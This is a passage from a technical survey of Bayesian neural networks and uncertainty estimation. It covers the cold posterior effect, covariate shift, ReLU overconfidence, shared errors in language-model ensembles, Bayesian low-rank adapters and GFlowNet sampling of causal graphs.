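| SGHMC with cyclical steps | 89.6% | 76.4% | 80.9% |
| SGHMC with cyclical steps and rescaled gradients | 87.5% | 73.4% | 79.7% |

On ordinary images, the reference beat the single network by six percentage points and the ensemble by one. On distorted images, it was six points behind the ensemble and no better than the single network. The two cyclical samplers agreed with the reference more often than plain Langevin sampling, but were less accurate on the distorted images. Izmailov and colleagues suggest that if an approximate Bayesian method does well on corrupted data, its approximation may be poor.

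A method that makes more mistakes could still give good warnings. The group tested this by using each method's confidence to separate CIFAR-10 images from other kinds of images. The near-exact posterior scored an AUROC of 0.857 against CIFAR-100, which contains similar photographs of other objects, and 0.881 against photographs of house numbers. The ensemble scored 0.853 on both. A specialised detector, which has no distribution over weights and measures how far an image's internal features lie from those of the training classes, scored 0.882 and 0.991. The near-exact posterior therefore gave slightly better warnings than the ensemble, but much worse ones than the detector on house numbers.

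Averaging did protect against some confident mistakes. For certain test images, some of the 720 networks gave the true class a probability near one and others gave it a probability near zero. Any network that gave it a probability near zero would have been confidently wrong by itself, but the average was well calibrated.

### Inputs that never vary in training

Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021), in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, explained much of the loss on distorted images. Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes but the correct answer for each input stays the same. Their simplest case comes from MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits whose corner pixels are always black (value zero).

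1. Each unit in the first layer adds up terms of the form wₖxₖ, a weight times a pixel. If pixel k is zero in every training image, the term is zero for any value of wₖ, and the likelihood does not depend on wₖ.
2. If the prior treats the weights as independent, Bayes' rule then leaves the distribution of wₖ unchanged: p(wₖ | D) = p(wₖ).
3. Every network drawn from the posterior therefore has a random wₖ from the prior. This does no harm as long as the pixel stays black.
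4. When noise brightens the pixel, each sampled network adds a different random amount to the unit's input, and later layers pass the disturbance on.

Ordinary training with a penalty on large weights pushes wₖ to zero, so brightening the pixel has no effect on the resulting network.

A linear model with two inputs, y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, shows the size of the effect. Suppose each weight has a prior standard deviation of 1, all training inputs have x₂ = 0, and the data narrow w₁ to 2.00 ± 0.05.

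| | Prediction at (1, 0) | Prediction at (1, 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Single network at the posterior's peak | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Average over the posterior | 2.00 ± 0.05 | 2.00 ± 3.00 |

In a linear model, only the spread of the predictions grows, and their average stays the same. A non-linear function changes the average as well. If the output is max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂), negative values become zero, which raises the average at (1, 3) from 2.00 to about 2.45. In an image classifier, many such changes can add up and outweigh the digit's effect on the output.

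The same thing happens when any weighted sum of inputs stays constant in training, even if none of the inputs is always zero. If two neighbouring pixels are always equal, for example, the data determine the sum of their weights, w₁ + w₂, but the difference, w₁ − w₂, keeps its prior spread. Convolutional networks apply the same small filter all over an image, so the constant sums that matter are those within patches the size of the filter.

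The experiments fit this explanation. Noise added only along the 50 directions in which MNIST images vary least reduced the accuracy of the Bayesian average but hardly affected the single network. Noise along the 50 directions of greatest variation affected the two about equally. With strong noise on all pixels, a fully connected network scored 43.2% with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and 70.6% with ordinary training, although both scored about 98% on clean digits. Very small training sets also leave many directions constant. With 50 training images, the Bayesian average scored 53.4% on clean digits and the single network 66.4%, but with 1,000 images their scores were equal.

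A factorised Gaussian scored 62.5% on the noisy digits. It cannot represent the full spread of w₁ − w₂ when the data fix w₁ + w₂, and here this limitation prevents some of the loss of accuracy. Deep ensembles largely avoid that loss because each member is trained in the ordinary way. Both methods therefore do better than the exact posterior on distorted images partly because they leave out some of its uncertainty.

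### A prior that follows the data

The exact posterior is not making a mathematical error here. The usual prior treats corner pixels as no less important than central ones, and the training images contain no evidence against this. Izmailov and colleagues therefore changed the prior on the first layer's weights to

w ~ N(0, αΣ + εI)

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the training inputs, α sets the overall scale and ε is a small constant. Directions in which the inputs vary a lot get a wide prior, and constant directions get a variance of only ε. In the linear example, ε = 0.0001 reduces the spread at (1, 3) from 3.00 to 0.06.

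With this prior, the accuracy of a convolutional network on noisy digits rose from 32.7% to 58.3%. The prior barely helped when fog or extra brightness shifted the average pixel value, so the group designed another prior that keeps the sum of each filter's weights near zero, which did help. On CIFAR-10 images with altered contrast, the Bayesian average was still worse than a single network. The new prior also failed when ten planted pixels revealed the correct label in training but not in testing, because those pixels vary a lot in training and the prior therefore allows them large weights.

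The new prior assumes that inputs that never varied in training do not matter. This is sensible for the corners of a photograph, but x₂ might instead be the dose of a second drug that no patient in the training data received. If the true w₂ is 1, the correct answer at (1, 3) is 5. The standard prior predicts 2 ± 3, which is a useful warning, while the new prior predicts 2.00 ± 0.06, which is wrong and has far too little uncertainty. The training data cannot show which prior is right, just as they could not reveal the hidden bit in Young's construction, so choosing between the priors requires outside knowledge of whether x₂ is more like a corner pixel or a drug dose.

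### The cold posterior effect

A year before the reference study, Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, reported that averaging over the posterior gave worse predictions than a single conventionally trained network, even on familiar data. Predictions improved when they artificially sharpened the posterior:

p_T(w | D) ∝ [p(D | w) × p(w)]^(1/T)

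T is a "temperature", which equals 1 in Bayes' rule. Lowering T concentrates probability on the best-fitting weights. For a Gaussian posterior, T multiplies the variance, so T = 0.01 cuts every standard deviation to a tenth. As T approaches zero, only the peak remains. They asked why anyone should try to approximate the true posterior more accurately if it predicts badly.

The reference study found good performance at T = 1, and in its film-review experiment no other temperature gave better accuracy or likelihood. To explain the disagreement, Izmailov and colleagues reran the 2020 code on CIFAR-10 with and without data augmentation, the common practice of adding randomly altered (for example, mirrored) copies of the training images.

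| ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy at T = 1 | Accuracy at T = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Batch normalisation, augmentation | 87.5% | 91.1% |
| Batch normalisation, no augmentation | 86.9% | 85.2% |
| Filter response normalisation, augmentation | 85.5% | 89.6% |
| Filter response normalisation, no augmentation | 84.3% | 80.8% |

Cooling helped only when the training data were augmented, with either method of rescaling the network's internal signals. A plausible reason is that the likelihood does not count the extra information in the altered copies, so the posterior is too wide and cooling narrows it.

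The likelihood may cause a similar problem even without augmentation. Suppose a data set contains only images that five people independently labelled the same way. If a network gives the label probability p, the probability that all five people choose it is p⁵. The standard likelihood uses p, which understates how informative the label is, so a sharper posterior would again be more accurate. Sommer and Rügamer attribute much of the cold posterior effect to augmentation and the choice of likelihood, and regard the original worry as outdated.

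Later evidence suggests that this isn't the whole explanation. Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin (2026), in *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks*, note that Nabarro and colleagues found in 2022 that the effect can persist even when the model treats augmentation in a principled way. Cheng and colleagues trained networks without augmentation on three image data sets, using seven approximation methods, four families of prior and temperatures from 1 down to 0.0000001. Cooling clearly helped factorised Gaussians, had mixed effects on the Laplace approximation, and made little difference to ensembles whose members repel one another during training. Changing the prior from a Gaussian to one that allows more extreme weights hardly mattered. They tuned each method only lightly and chose settings by accuracy, which may have put some methods at a disadvantage. IVON,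 for instance, was among the weakest methods here, but it beat ordinary training in the experiments by Shen and colleagues.

Cheng and colleagues offer a possible explanation, based on a 2026 result by Odgers and colleagues that factorised Gaussians can make the spread of weights too small but the spread of predictions too large. In the earlier example, where the data fix the sum of two weights to within 0.1, the factorised Gaussian gives both w₁ + w₂ and w₁ − w₂ a standard deviation of 0.14, which is too large for the sum and far too small for the difference. Setting the temperature T to 0.5 reduces both to 0.10. This corrects the uncertainty of predictions for inputs like the training data, which depend on the sum, but makes predictions that depend on the difference even more overconfident. Tuning the temperature on familiar data, as Cheng and colleagues recommend, could therefore make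 unfamiliar data harder to detect.

Cooling can also help under distribution shift, because it shrinks the random weights on dead pixels along with everything else. In the reference study, cooling to T = 0.001 made a small network as robust to noise on MNIST digits as ordinary training did. In the later experiments on covariate shift, cooling helped with some kinds of noise but helped little with other distortions.

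### Why ReLU networks grow confident far from the data

Most of the networks discussed so far use the ReLU function, max(0, a). Along a straight line leading away from the training data, each unit eventually stays on or stays off, and the network's output becomes a linear function of distance. A two-class classifier turns its final score f into a probability, 1/(1 + e^(−f)). If f grows as 0.5 times the distance r, the probability is 0.92 at r = 5, 0.993 at r = 10 and 0.99995 at r = 20. Unless the slope is zero, the network's prediction approaches complete certainty as inputs get farther from the training data.

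Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig proved in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (2020) that a Gaussian distribution over the last layer's weights prevents this. Let φ(x) be the fixed features that the earlier layers compute, and let the last layer's weights have mean μ and covariance S. The score then has mean m = μᵀφ(x) and variance v = φ(x)ᵀSφ(x), and a standard approximation for the averaged probability is

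P ≈ 1/(1 + e^(−z)), with z = m / √(1 + πv/8)

Far from the data, m grows in proportion to r and v in proportion to r², so z levels off. Its absolute value never exceeds ‖μ‖ / √(πλ/8), where ‖μ‖ is the length of μ and λ is the smallest variance of the weights in any direction.

If the slope in the example is 0.5 ± 0.3, the confidence levels off at 93%. If it is 0.5 ± 0.1, the confidence levels off at 99.97%, and a false prediction would still pass a 99% threshold. The limit is below 99% only if the mean slope is less than about 2.9 times its standard deviation. The theorem guarantees only that the limit is below 100%, and the limit rises as more data narrow the distribution. The theorem also doesn't help when an unfamiliar input has features that resemble familiar ones. However, the protection it gives requires only a rough Gaussian over the weights of one layer, not an accurate posterior.

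### Wide weight distributions with certain predictions

The weights on dead pixels keep their prior spread because the data contain no information about them. Research from 2026 shows that weights can stay widely spread even when the data determine every prediction.

Kobialka, Sommer and colleagues (2026), in *On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors*, start with a linear network that has one input and M hidden units:

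f(x) = Σ w₁ₘ w₂ₘ x, with the sum running over the M units

The prediction depends only on β, the sum of the products w₁ₘw₂ₘ over the M hidden units. Suppose the data fix β at exactly 1. With one hidden unit, w₁w₂ must equal 1, so either weight determines the other. With 100 units, a given pair can take almost any values because the other 99 can make up the difference. If each weight has a prior variance of τ², its variance given β is τ² plus a correction that shrinks as 1/M², and the covariance between the two weights of a unit is β/M, or 0.01 here. Each weight's distribution is therefore almost exactly the same as its prior, although the function is fully known. Kobialka and colleagues call this "prior conformity".

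ReLU networks have a similar freedom. A unit with an incoming weight of 2 and an outgoing weight of 3 contributes 6x for positive x. Two units with incoming weights of about 1.41 and outgoing weights of about 2.12 contribute 3x each, so they can replace it without changing the output. The squared weights sum to 13 either way, so a Gaussian prior gives both versions the same density. The same is true if the contribution is split in any other proportion, such as 90% and 10%. A network with spare units therefore has continuous families of equally probable solutions, in addition to the separate copies that come from swapping units. In the experiments, larger networks had smoother and less fragmented weight posteriors, which may help explain why sampling works as well as it does.

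Kobialka and colleagues defend the ordinary Gaussian prior. Their argument is convincing for redundant weights, but not for the weights on dead pixels, where the same prior causes harm. The spread of the weights alone does not distinguish the two cases. Redundant settings make the same prediction for every possible input, whereas settings that differ in the weights on a dead pixel agree on the training data and disagree elsewhere.

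Rügamer (2026), in *On the Epistemic Uncertainty of Overparametrized Neural Networks*, studies how redundant weights affect the posterior as the amount of data grows without limit. He considers networks with one hidden layer and inputs that vary in every direction, which rules out dead pixels. If the network is exactly as large as it needs to be, the posterior narrows to isolated points, one for each way of ordering the hidden units. A deep ensemble converges to a distribution of the same shape, so it captures the posterior correctly in this special case. If the network has spare units, the posterior does not narrow to points even with infinite data. The variance of the predictions falls to zero in both cases.

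Rügamer counts the remaining spread of the weights as epistemic uncertainty and proposes measuring it by their total variance. Whether this spread is epistemic uncertainty depends on the definition. If the term means uncertainty about which explanation of the data is right, weight settings that compute the same function are not rival explanations, and mutual information correctly gives zero. Total weight variance would be a poor warning signal, because adding spare units can increase it without making any prediction less certain.

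The spread of the weights can even increase while the uncertainty of the predictions decreases. In *Hidden Axis of Uncertainty*, Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) trained graph neural networks to predict chemical properties from a molecule's atoms and bonds. Only the output layer had a distribution over its weights, a factorised Gaussian. When the training data grew from 1% to 20% of the available set, the average standard deviation of those weights rose from 0.05 to 0.11, while the uncertainty of the predictions fell. The pattern was the same on all six data sets.

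The variance of a prediction in this design is approximately

Var(y) ≈ Σ zᵢ²σᵢ²

where zᵢ is the i-th feature that the earlier layers compute for the molecule and σᵢ is the standard deviation of its output weight. With more data, the networks put more of the signal into features whose weights had a small σᵢ. Suppose there are two features, with z = (2, 2) and σ = (0.05, 0.05) at first, and z = (3, 0.1) and σ = (0.02, 0.20) after more training data. The average σ rises from 0.05 to 0.11, but the standard deviation of the prediction falls from 0.14 to 0.06.

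Choi and colleagues tested this account by penalising the features in ways that disrupt the alignment, and predictive uncertainty rose. The penalties also made the predictions less accurate, so the test does not isolate alignment as the cause. The researchers do not claim to know why the weights spread out. Prior conformity suggests one possibility, that weights on little-used features drift back towards the prior because the data hardly constrain them.

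In the two-feature example, the prediction for an unfamiliar molecule with z = (3, 2) would have a standard deviation of 0.40, more than six times that for a familiar one. But if the earlier layers computed z = (3, 0.1) for the unfamiliar molecule, as they do for a familiar one, the two predictions would be equally confident.

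## Errors that every sampled network shares

In the molecule networks of Choi and colleagues, only the output weights varied, so every sampled network shared any errors from the earlier layers. Networks trained separately from different random starts share less, but they still have the same design, the same number of weights and usually the same training data. If any of these leads all the networks to the same wrong answer, comparing their answers won't reveal the error.

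Suppose the true function is y = x², the training inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 1, and the candidates are all the straight lines. The best line is flat, at y = 1/3. With 10,000 training points, the posterior is concentrated on lines very close to this one. At x = 2 they all predict about 0.33, with a standard deviation of about 0.01, but the true value is 4. A better sampler would not help, because no straight line matches the curve. More data from the same range would only make the lines agree more closely.

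### Visible and invisible loss

*Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) estimates how much of a language model's error is shared in this way. A language model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Its loss L is the average of −log q(y), where q(y) is the probability it gave to the token that came next. Even a perfect model would have some loss, because text is not fully predictable. This irreducible loss, E, is the aleatoric part. The rest, L − E, is the reducible loss, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones.

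Now take S networks with predictions q₁ to q_S and combine them by averaging the logarithms of their probabilities:

q_pool(y) = [q₁(y) × … × q_S(y)]^(1/S) / Z

Z is the sum of the numerator over all tokens, so that the pooled probabilities add up to one. Taking −log of both sides and averaging over the text gives

L(pool) = mean L of the members + average of log Z

Z is never above one, so pooling can only lower the loss. The reduction, −log Z on average, is the "spread" of the ensemble. Subtracting E then splits the average member's reducible loss into two parts:

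mean L − E = [mean L − L(pool)] + [L(pool) − E]

The first bracket is the spread, the visible part, and the second is the pool's own reducible loss, the invisible part. Z depends only on the networks' predictions, not on the true probabilities or the actual next token. When all the networks make the same prediction, Z equals one and the spread is zero, however wrong that prediction is.

In this made-up example, the next word is "yes" or "no", each with a true probability of 0.5, so E is 1 bit:

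| | Networks give "yes" 0.8 and 0.2 | Networks give "yes" 0.8 and 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean loss of the two networks | 1.322 | 1.529 |
| Mean reducible loss | 0.322 | 0.529 |
| Pooled probability of "yes" | 0.50 | 0.86 |
| Spread (visible) | 0.322 | 0.015 |
| Pool's reducible loss (invisible) | 0 | 0.515 |

In the first case, the networks' errors are opposite, so pooling removes them. In the second, both networks err in the same direction, and only 3% of their reducible loss is visible. Mutual information, the usual measure of epistemic uncertainty, is only 0.014 bits in the second case, so it doesn't capture the shared error either.

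### Measurements from 72 sets of public models

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured spread in 72 ensembles of public language models. In some, the members differ only in their random seeds. Others combine different releases or training recipes, and the largest is a pair of DeepSeek models with 671 billion weights each. The group also trained small models that predict text one byte at a time, in 35 combinations of size and training budget. To limit overlap with the training data, they tested on web pages collected in August 2026.

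Both parts of the loss fell roughly as a power of the number of weights, N. The spread was proportional to N^(−γ) and the invisible loss to N^(−α):

| Family | Weights per model | γ (spread) | α (invisible loss) | Projected visible share at 1 trillion weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 70 million to 405 million | 0.200 | 0.285 | 19% (12–23%) |
| DataDecide, trained on C4 | 76 million to 1.3 billion | 0.162 | 0.240 | 17% (10–20%) |
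| DataDecide, trained on Dolma | 191 million to 1.3 billion | 0.152 | 0.256 | 19% (11–23%) |
| Qwen2.5 paired with Qwen3 | 0.5 billion to 15 billion | 0.118 | 0.276 | 33% (17–42%) |
| Delphi | 447 million to 9.7 billion | 0.200 | 0.326 | 20% (11–25%) |
| Byte-level models | 0.9 million to 170 million | 0.082 | 0.170 | 13% (11–14%) |

Making the Delphi models ten times larger cuts the spread by 37% and the invisible loss by 53%. Larger networks therefore disagree less, but their disagreement accounts for a larger share of their reducible loss. In ensembles whose members differed only in their seeds, disagreement never accounted for more than about 15% of the average network's reducible loss, even after a correction that estimates the spread of a very large ensemble from two or more members. The rest of that reducible loss was common to the whole ensemble.

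The exponents are not known to three decimal places. Including the two smallest Pythia sizes changes γ from 0.200 to 0.138. The projections to a trillion weights assume that the invisible loss follows a power law. A power law for the total reducible loss fits the data equally well, but under it the visible share would eventually pass 100%, which is impossible.

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues attribute the invisible part mainly to limited capacity, meaning that networks of a given size cannot represent the true probabilities. This explanation is probably too narrow, as they partly acknowledge, because networks trained on the same data in the same way also share errors from missing data and imperfect training.

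Invisible loss can come from vague predictions as well as confident mistakes. A model that ignored the context and always predicted each word's overall frequency would be perfectly calibrated, but it would miss everything the context reveals about the next word. The uncertainty caused by its ignorance would look like randomness in the text. The public models seem to have a milder form of this problem on ordinary text. Corrections based only on their predictions lowered the loss of 45 of them by less than 0.34%, so there was little overconfidence that such corrections could detect. Much of the shared error on familiar text therefore probably makes predictions vague. Good calibration on familiar text does not guarantee good calibration on unfamiliar inputs, as the straight lines at x = 2 show.

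Spread can also help locate errors that it does not fully measure. The group used a stronger model as a stand-in for the truth and tried to predict how far the ensemble's members were from it on each passage. For the largest Qwen pair, spread explained 54% of the variance in this distance, while the entropy of a single model's prediction explained 10%. For Delphi, the figures were 35% and 12%. For the byte-level models, entropy predicted the distance better than spread at every size. The stand-in for the Qwen pairs was also a Qwen model, so the test misses any errors common to that family.

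### How much text is really unpredictable?

Nobody knows the value of E, but Ravanbakhsh and colleagues estimate it by fitting the loss curves of five families together and finding the value they all approach. Their best estimate is 0.317 nats per byte (a nat is about 1.44 bits), with a range of 0.260 to 0.334. The upper end is the lowest loss that any tested model achieved, since E cannot be higher than that.

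The measured spread and its exponent do not depend on E, but the visible share does. Dividing Delphi's measured spread by its reducible loss gives:

| Assumed E | Visible share, 447 million weights | Visible share, 9.7 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| 0.334 | 9.3% | 14.4% |
| 0.317 | 8.9% | 12.6% |
| 0.260 | 7.6% | 8.7% |
| 0 | 4.6% | 3.6% |

A lower E makes the visible share smaller and its growth slower. For the public families, the share shrinks instead of growing when E is below a threshold, which is between 0.14 and 0.20 depending on the family. These thresholds are outside the estimated range of E, but that range depends on the fitted curves. The finding that most of the error is shared is much more reliable, because it holds for every value of E in the table.

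The estimate matters even more for deciding whether to train two networks or one larger one. With equal compute, most of the ensembles did worse than a larger single model, though the gap narrowed as the models grew. For DataDecide, the predicted size at which a pair overtakes a single model with the same training compute ranges from 20 billion to 750 billion weights per member, depending on E.

### Networks with a shared training history

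Training several large models from scratch is expensive. A cheaper way to get an ensemble is late branching, in which one network is trained part of the way and copies of it then continue separately. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues tested this with their byte-level models, giving each copy the remaining data in a different order. Compared with fully independent training, the share of the spread lost was about

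0.857 × (b/T)^0.445

where b/T is the fraction of training that the copies share. Sharing the first half loses about 63% of the spread, and sharing the first 90% loses about 82%. The formula cannot hold all the way, because copies that share all their training are identical and must lose 100%. It also comes from small models, with a single shared parent at each size.

The lost diversity is hard to restore. Rewarding a branch for disagreeing with its parent increased the spread to 2.3 to 2.7 times its previous value, but the individual networks' predictions got worse, which cancelled 93% to 106% of the gain. The ensemble's uncertainty estimate rose largely because its members had become less accurate.

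### Bayesian adapters for large language models

Nearly all the affordable weight-space methods for large language models start from one pre-trained network, so they branch very late. Most use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the pre-trained weight matrix W₀ and learns a small correction:

W = W₀ + BA

B is a tall, thin matrix and A is a short, wide one. If the full matrix is 4,096 by 4,096 and the rank is 8, B and A together have 65,536 entries, 256 times fewer than the full matrix. A distribution over these entries is much easier to handle than one over all the weights.

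*Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (Yang and colleagues, 2023) introduced Laplace-LoRA, which applies the Laplace approximation to the adapter after ordinary training. *BLoB* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2024) instead learns the distribution during fine-tuning, by variational inference. It puts a factorised Gaussian on the entries of the adapter matrix A but trains the other matrix, B, as ordinary weights, because random values in both matrices made training too noisy. It averages predictions over ten samples of A.

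*Training-Free Bayesianization for Low-Rank Adapters of Large Language Models* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that adds random noise to a trained adapter. A binary search finds the largest noise level that changes the loss on a set of familiar examples by no more than a small tolerance, such as 0.3%. Under certain conditions, this is equivalent to a form of variational inference. But a single number, chosen using familiar data, sets the width of the whole distribution. The simplest alternative is a deep ensemble of adapters.

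Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2, with 7 billion weights, on elementary science questions. On new questions of the same kind, the calibration error was 0.126 with an ordinary adapter, 0.087 with Laplace-LoRA and 0.038 with BLoB. They then tested the same models on other questions:

| Calibration error | Other school science | College chemistry | College physics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adapter | 0.222 | 0.217 | 0.296 |
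| Three adapters averaged | 0.076 | 0.120 | 0.175 |
| Laplace-LoRA | 0.058 | 0.108 | 0.139 |
| BLoB | 0.096 | 0.098 | 0.183 |

All three Bayesian or ensemble methods helped considerably, but BLoB lost its clear lead when the questions changed. On college physics, every method in the table answered only 29% to 32% correctly, and the best was still off by 14 percentage points on average.

Temperature scaling, a much simpler method, may achieve a good part of this. It divides the network's final scores by one number, chosen on held-out data, which makes all its predictions less confident (or more so) without any distribution over weights. In *Bayesian Adaptation Gym*, Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues (2026) compared it with the Bayesian adapters on Qwen3 models and found it competitive on the usual question sets. They argue that these sets are poor tests because the models learn almost nothing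 new from fine-tuning. On one set, accuracy was 91.2% before fine-tuning and 91.8% after.

The Bayesian methods had a clearer advantage when training data were scarce, but it disappeared as the training set grew. When the group added heavy noise to medical images, ordinary adapters stayed confident in their wrong answers, while most of the Bayesian ones became much less certain. Temperature scaling again did about as well. The strongest evidence for the Bayesian adapters came from active learning, where a model starts with ten labelled examples and repeatedly chooses ten more. All the Bayesian methods except Laplace-LoRA gave better probabilities than ordinary adapters in this setting. But each method both chose the examples and made the final predictions, so the result does not show how much of the gain came from choosing better examples.

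The sampling methods need ten passes through the network per prediction. Laplace-LoRA avoids that, but its memory use grows steeply with model size.

### Uncertainty about which experts to use

Many large language models are now mixtures of experts. In each mixture-of-experts layer, a small router scores a set of subnetworks, called experts, and sends each token to the few with the highest scores. *Bayesian Mixture-of-Experts* (Li, 2025) argues that a wrong routing choice in an early layer can corrupt everything computed after it.

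*Variational Routing* (Li and Wicker, 2026) replaces the router's fixed scores with a Gaussian distribution whose mean and covariance depend on the token. The model averages the routing probabilities over samples from this distribution before picking the experts. This is a distribution over routing decisions, and the experts' weights stay fixed. *Bayesian Mixture of Experts For Large Language Models* (2025) instead applies a Laplace approximation to the experts.

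On a Granite model with 3 billion weights, variational routing reduced the calibration error on science questions from 0.252 to 0.015. Accuracy was almost unchanged at 74%, and the method needed about 1% more computation. The average AUROC for telling familiar questions from unfamiliar ones rose from 0.65 to 0.75, and about four fifths of this gain came from the two distant subjects, medicine and law. On two sets of science questions from another source, the AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.71 for the harder set and stayed at 0.61 for the easier one. Li and Wicker compared their method with a fixed temperature inside the router, but not with ordinary temperature scaling of the final output, which Samplawski and colleagues found hard to beat on the same question set. All the tests used multiple-choice questions.

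### What adapters leave fixed

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues also measured the spread of LoRA ensembles directly. They froze byte-level models after 62.5% of the training budget and trained pairs of adapters on the remaining data. The pairs had only 9% to 18% of the spread of two independently trained networks. Copies trained from the same point with all their weights free had two to four times the spread of the adapters. Raising the adapter rank did not close the gap. The adapters also used a different optimiser, so the low rank may not be the only cause.

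Mühlematter and colleagues reported good diversity for LoRA ensembles in classification, but they compared them with other networks fine-tuned from a shared starting point. The two results are compatible because adapters can differ usefully in what they learn from the new task while agreeing on almost everything from pre-training.

This limits what we can conclude from the gains in calibration. If pre-training has left a false belief in W₀ and fine-tuning doesn't change it, every sample from Laplace-LoRA or BLoB will contain that belief. A small spread can still be a useful warning if it is larger on unfamiliar inputs. The Llama 3 result that Sommer and Rügamer cite suggests that it sometimes is, since sampling a fraction of the weights improved the detection of unfamiliar text. But when all the samples share a false belief, their disagreement about it is zero, and multiplying the spread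 by a constant would leave it at zero.

Semantic entropy, a method from Kuhn and colleagues, requires no distribution over weights. It samples many answers to a question from a single network, groups those that mean the same thing, and computes the entropy of the groups. If nine answers out of ten give the same date in different words and one gives another date, the entropy is 0.47 bits. This can catch made-up answers that vary from sample to sample. Shi and colleagues object that the method misses the model's true uncertainty because it ignores uncertainty about the weights. A network may give the same wrong date every time, with an entropy of zero, even though a second network trained from another seed would give a different date. An ensemble could reveal that error, but neither method will reveal it if the wrong date comes from the training data and both networks have learned it.

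## How a network learns to sample causal graphs

Other methods put the distribution over explicit hypotheses instead of weights, and the best-tested ones use causal graphs. A graph is short to write down, and a computer can score it against data. With five variables, a computer can list every graph and calculate the exact posterior.

### Graphs, interventions and equivalence classes

A causal graph has one node per variable and an arrow from each variable to every variable it directly affects. *Amortized Inference for Causal Structure Learning* (Lorch, Sussex and colleagues, 2022) defines a direct effect through an intervention, written do(x), which sets a variable from outside. The variable x directly affects y if setting x to different values changes the distribution of y while all variables other than x and y are held fixed. Switching off a gene in the laboratory is an intervention, whereas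 finding cells in which the gene happens to be inactive is only an observation.

Most methods consider only directed acyclic graphs, in which no path of arrows leads back to where it started. The variables with arrows into X are the parents of X, and the graph splits the joint probability of all d variables into a product:

P(X₁, …, X_d) = P(X₁ | parents of X₁) × … × P(X_d | parents of X_d)

Take three genes A, B and C. In the chain A → B → C, gene A affects C through B. In the fork A ← B → C, gene B affects both of the others. The products are

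chain: P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | B)

fork: P(B) × P(A | B) × P(C | B)

The first two factors multiply to P(A, B) in both cases, so any distribution that fits one graph also fits the other. Both graphs imply that A and C are independent once B is known. The reversed chain A ← B ← C implies the same, and these three graphs form a Markov equivalence class. The graph A → B ← C does not belong to it, because in that graph A and C are independent only while B is unknown.

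Experiments can separate graphs that observations cannot:

| Graph | Does switching off A change C? | What does switching off B change? |
|---|---|---|
| A → B → C | Yes | C |
| A ← B → C | No | A and C |
| A ← B ← C | No | A |

Suppose the data have ruled out every graph except these three, which had equal priors. If the score treats equivalent graphs alike, each has a posterior probability of one third, so the probability that switching off A changes C is also one third. A method that returned only the fork would put that probability at zero. More observations would not change the posterior, but one experiment on B would identify the right graph.

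The number of directed acyclic graphs grows extremely fast with the number of variables, from 25 on three variables to 29,281 on five and about 4 × 10^18 on ten. At a million graphs per second, scoring all those on ten variables would take about 130,000 years. Some exact algorithms avoid listing every graph, but *Scaling Up Bayesian DAG Sampling* (Nikzad, Zhilkin and colleagues, 2025) puts their limit at about twenty variables.

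Researchers have long sampled causal graphs with Markov chain Monte Carlo, which adds, removes or reverses one arrow at a time. In *GFlowNets for AI-driven scientific discovery*, Jain, Deleu and colleagues (2023) point out that such a chain can take exponentially long to get from one group of plausible graphs to another if the graphs in between are implausible. They add that variational inference tends to miss most of these groups.

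### Building a graph arrow by arrow

A GFlowNet, short for generative flow network, builds an object in steps. Researchers first used the method in 2021 to propose varied molecules. Deleu, Góis and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian Structure Learning with Generative Flow Networks*, adapted it to causal graphs and named the result DAG-GFlowNet. It works as follows:

1. The program starts with all the variables and no arrows.
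2. A neural network takes the current graph as input. It outputs a probability of stopping and a probability for each arrow that the program could add.
3. A mask sets the probability to zero for arrows that are already present or would close a cycle.
4. The program chooses at random, using these probabilities. If it picks an arrow, it adds it and returns to step 2.
5. If it stops, the current graph is the sample. Its score is R(G) = P(D | G) × P(G), the likelihood times the prior.

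The likelihood P(D | G) is an average over the possible strengths of the effects in the graph. It has an exact formula for simple models, such as those with linear effects and Gaussian noise. By Bayes' rule, R(G) is the posterior multiplied by the unknown constant P(D).

The network is trained to sample each graph with a frequency proportional to its score, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning looks for actions that bring the highest score. Every sample starts from the empty graph, so a trained network can produce consecutive samples from groups of graphs that a Markov chain would rarely move between. However, the scores depend on the data, so the network must be retrained for each new data set.

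### Why the samples follow the posterior

Let G′ be the graph G with one more arrow. Training tries to satisfy the following equation, called detailed balance, for every such pair:

R(G) × P(G′ | G) × P(stop | G′) = R(G′) × P_B(G | G′) × P(stop | G)

P(G′ | G) is the network's probability of adding the arrow. P_B(G | G′) is the probability of returning from G′ to G by removing one of its arrows at random, which is 1/k when G′ has k arrows. The program can add those k arrows in k! different orders, so without this term it would sample graphs with many arrows too often.

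If the equation holds everywhere, the samples follow the posterior exactly. The proof takes four steps:

1. Define F(G) = R(G) / P(stop | G). The equation then becomes P(G′ | G) / P_B(G | G′) = F(G′) / F(G).
2. Multiply these ratios along one route from the empty graph G₀ to G. The intermediate values of F cancel, leaving P(route) = P_B(route) × F(G) / F(G₀).
3. Add up all k! routes. Their backward probabilities sum to one, because removing arrows from G always ends at the empty graph. The probability of reaching G is therefore F(G) / F(G₀).
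4. Multiply by P(stop | G). The probability of sampling G is R(G) / F(G₀).

F(G₀) is the same for every graph, so the sampling probabilities are proportional to the scores. Because the probabilities add up to one, F(G₀) must equal P(D), the sum that was too large to compute directly.

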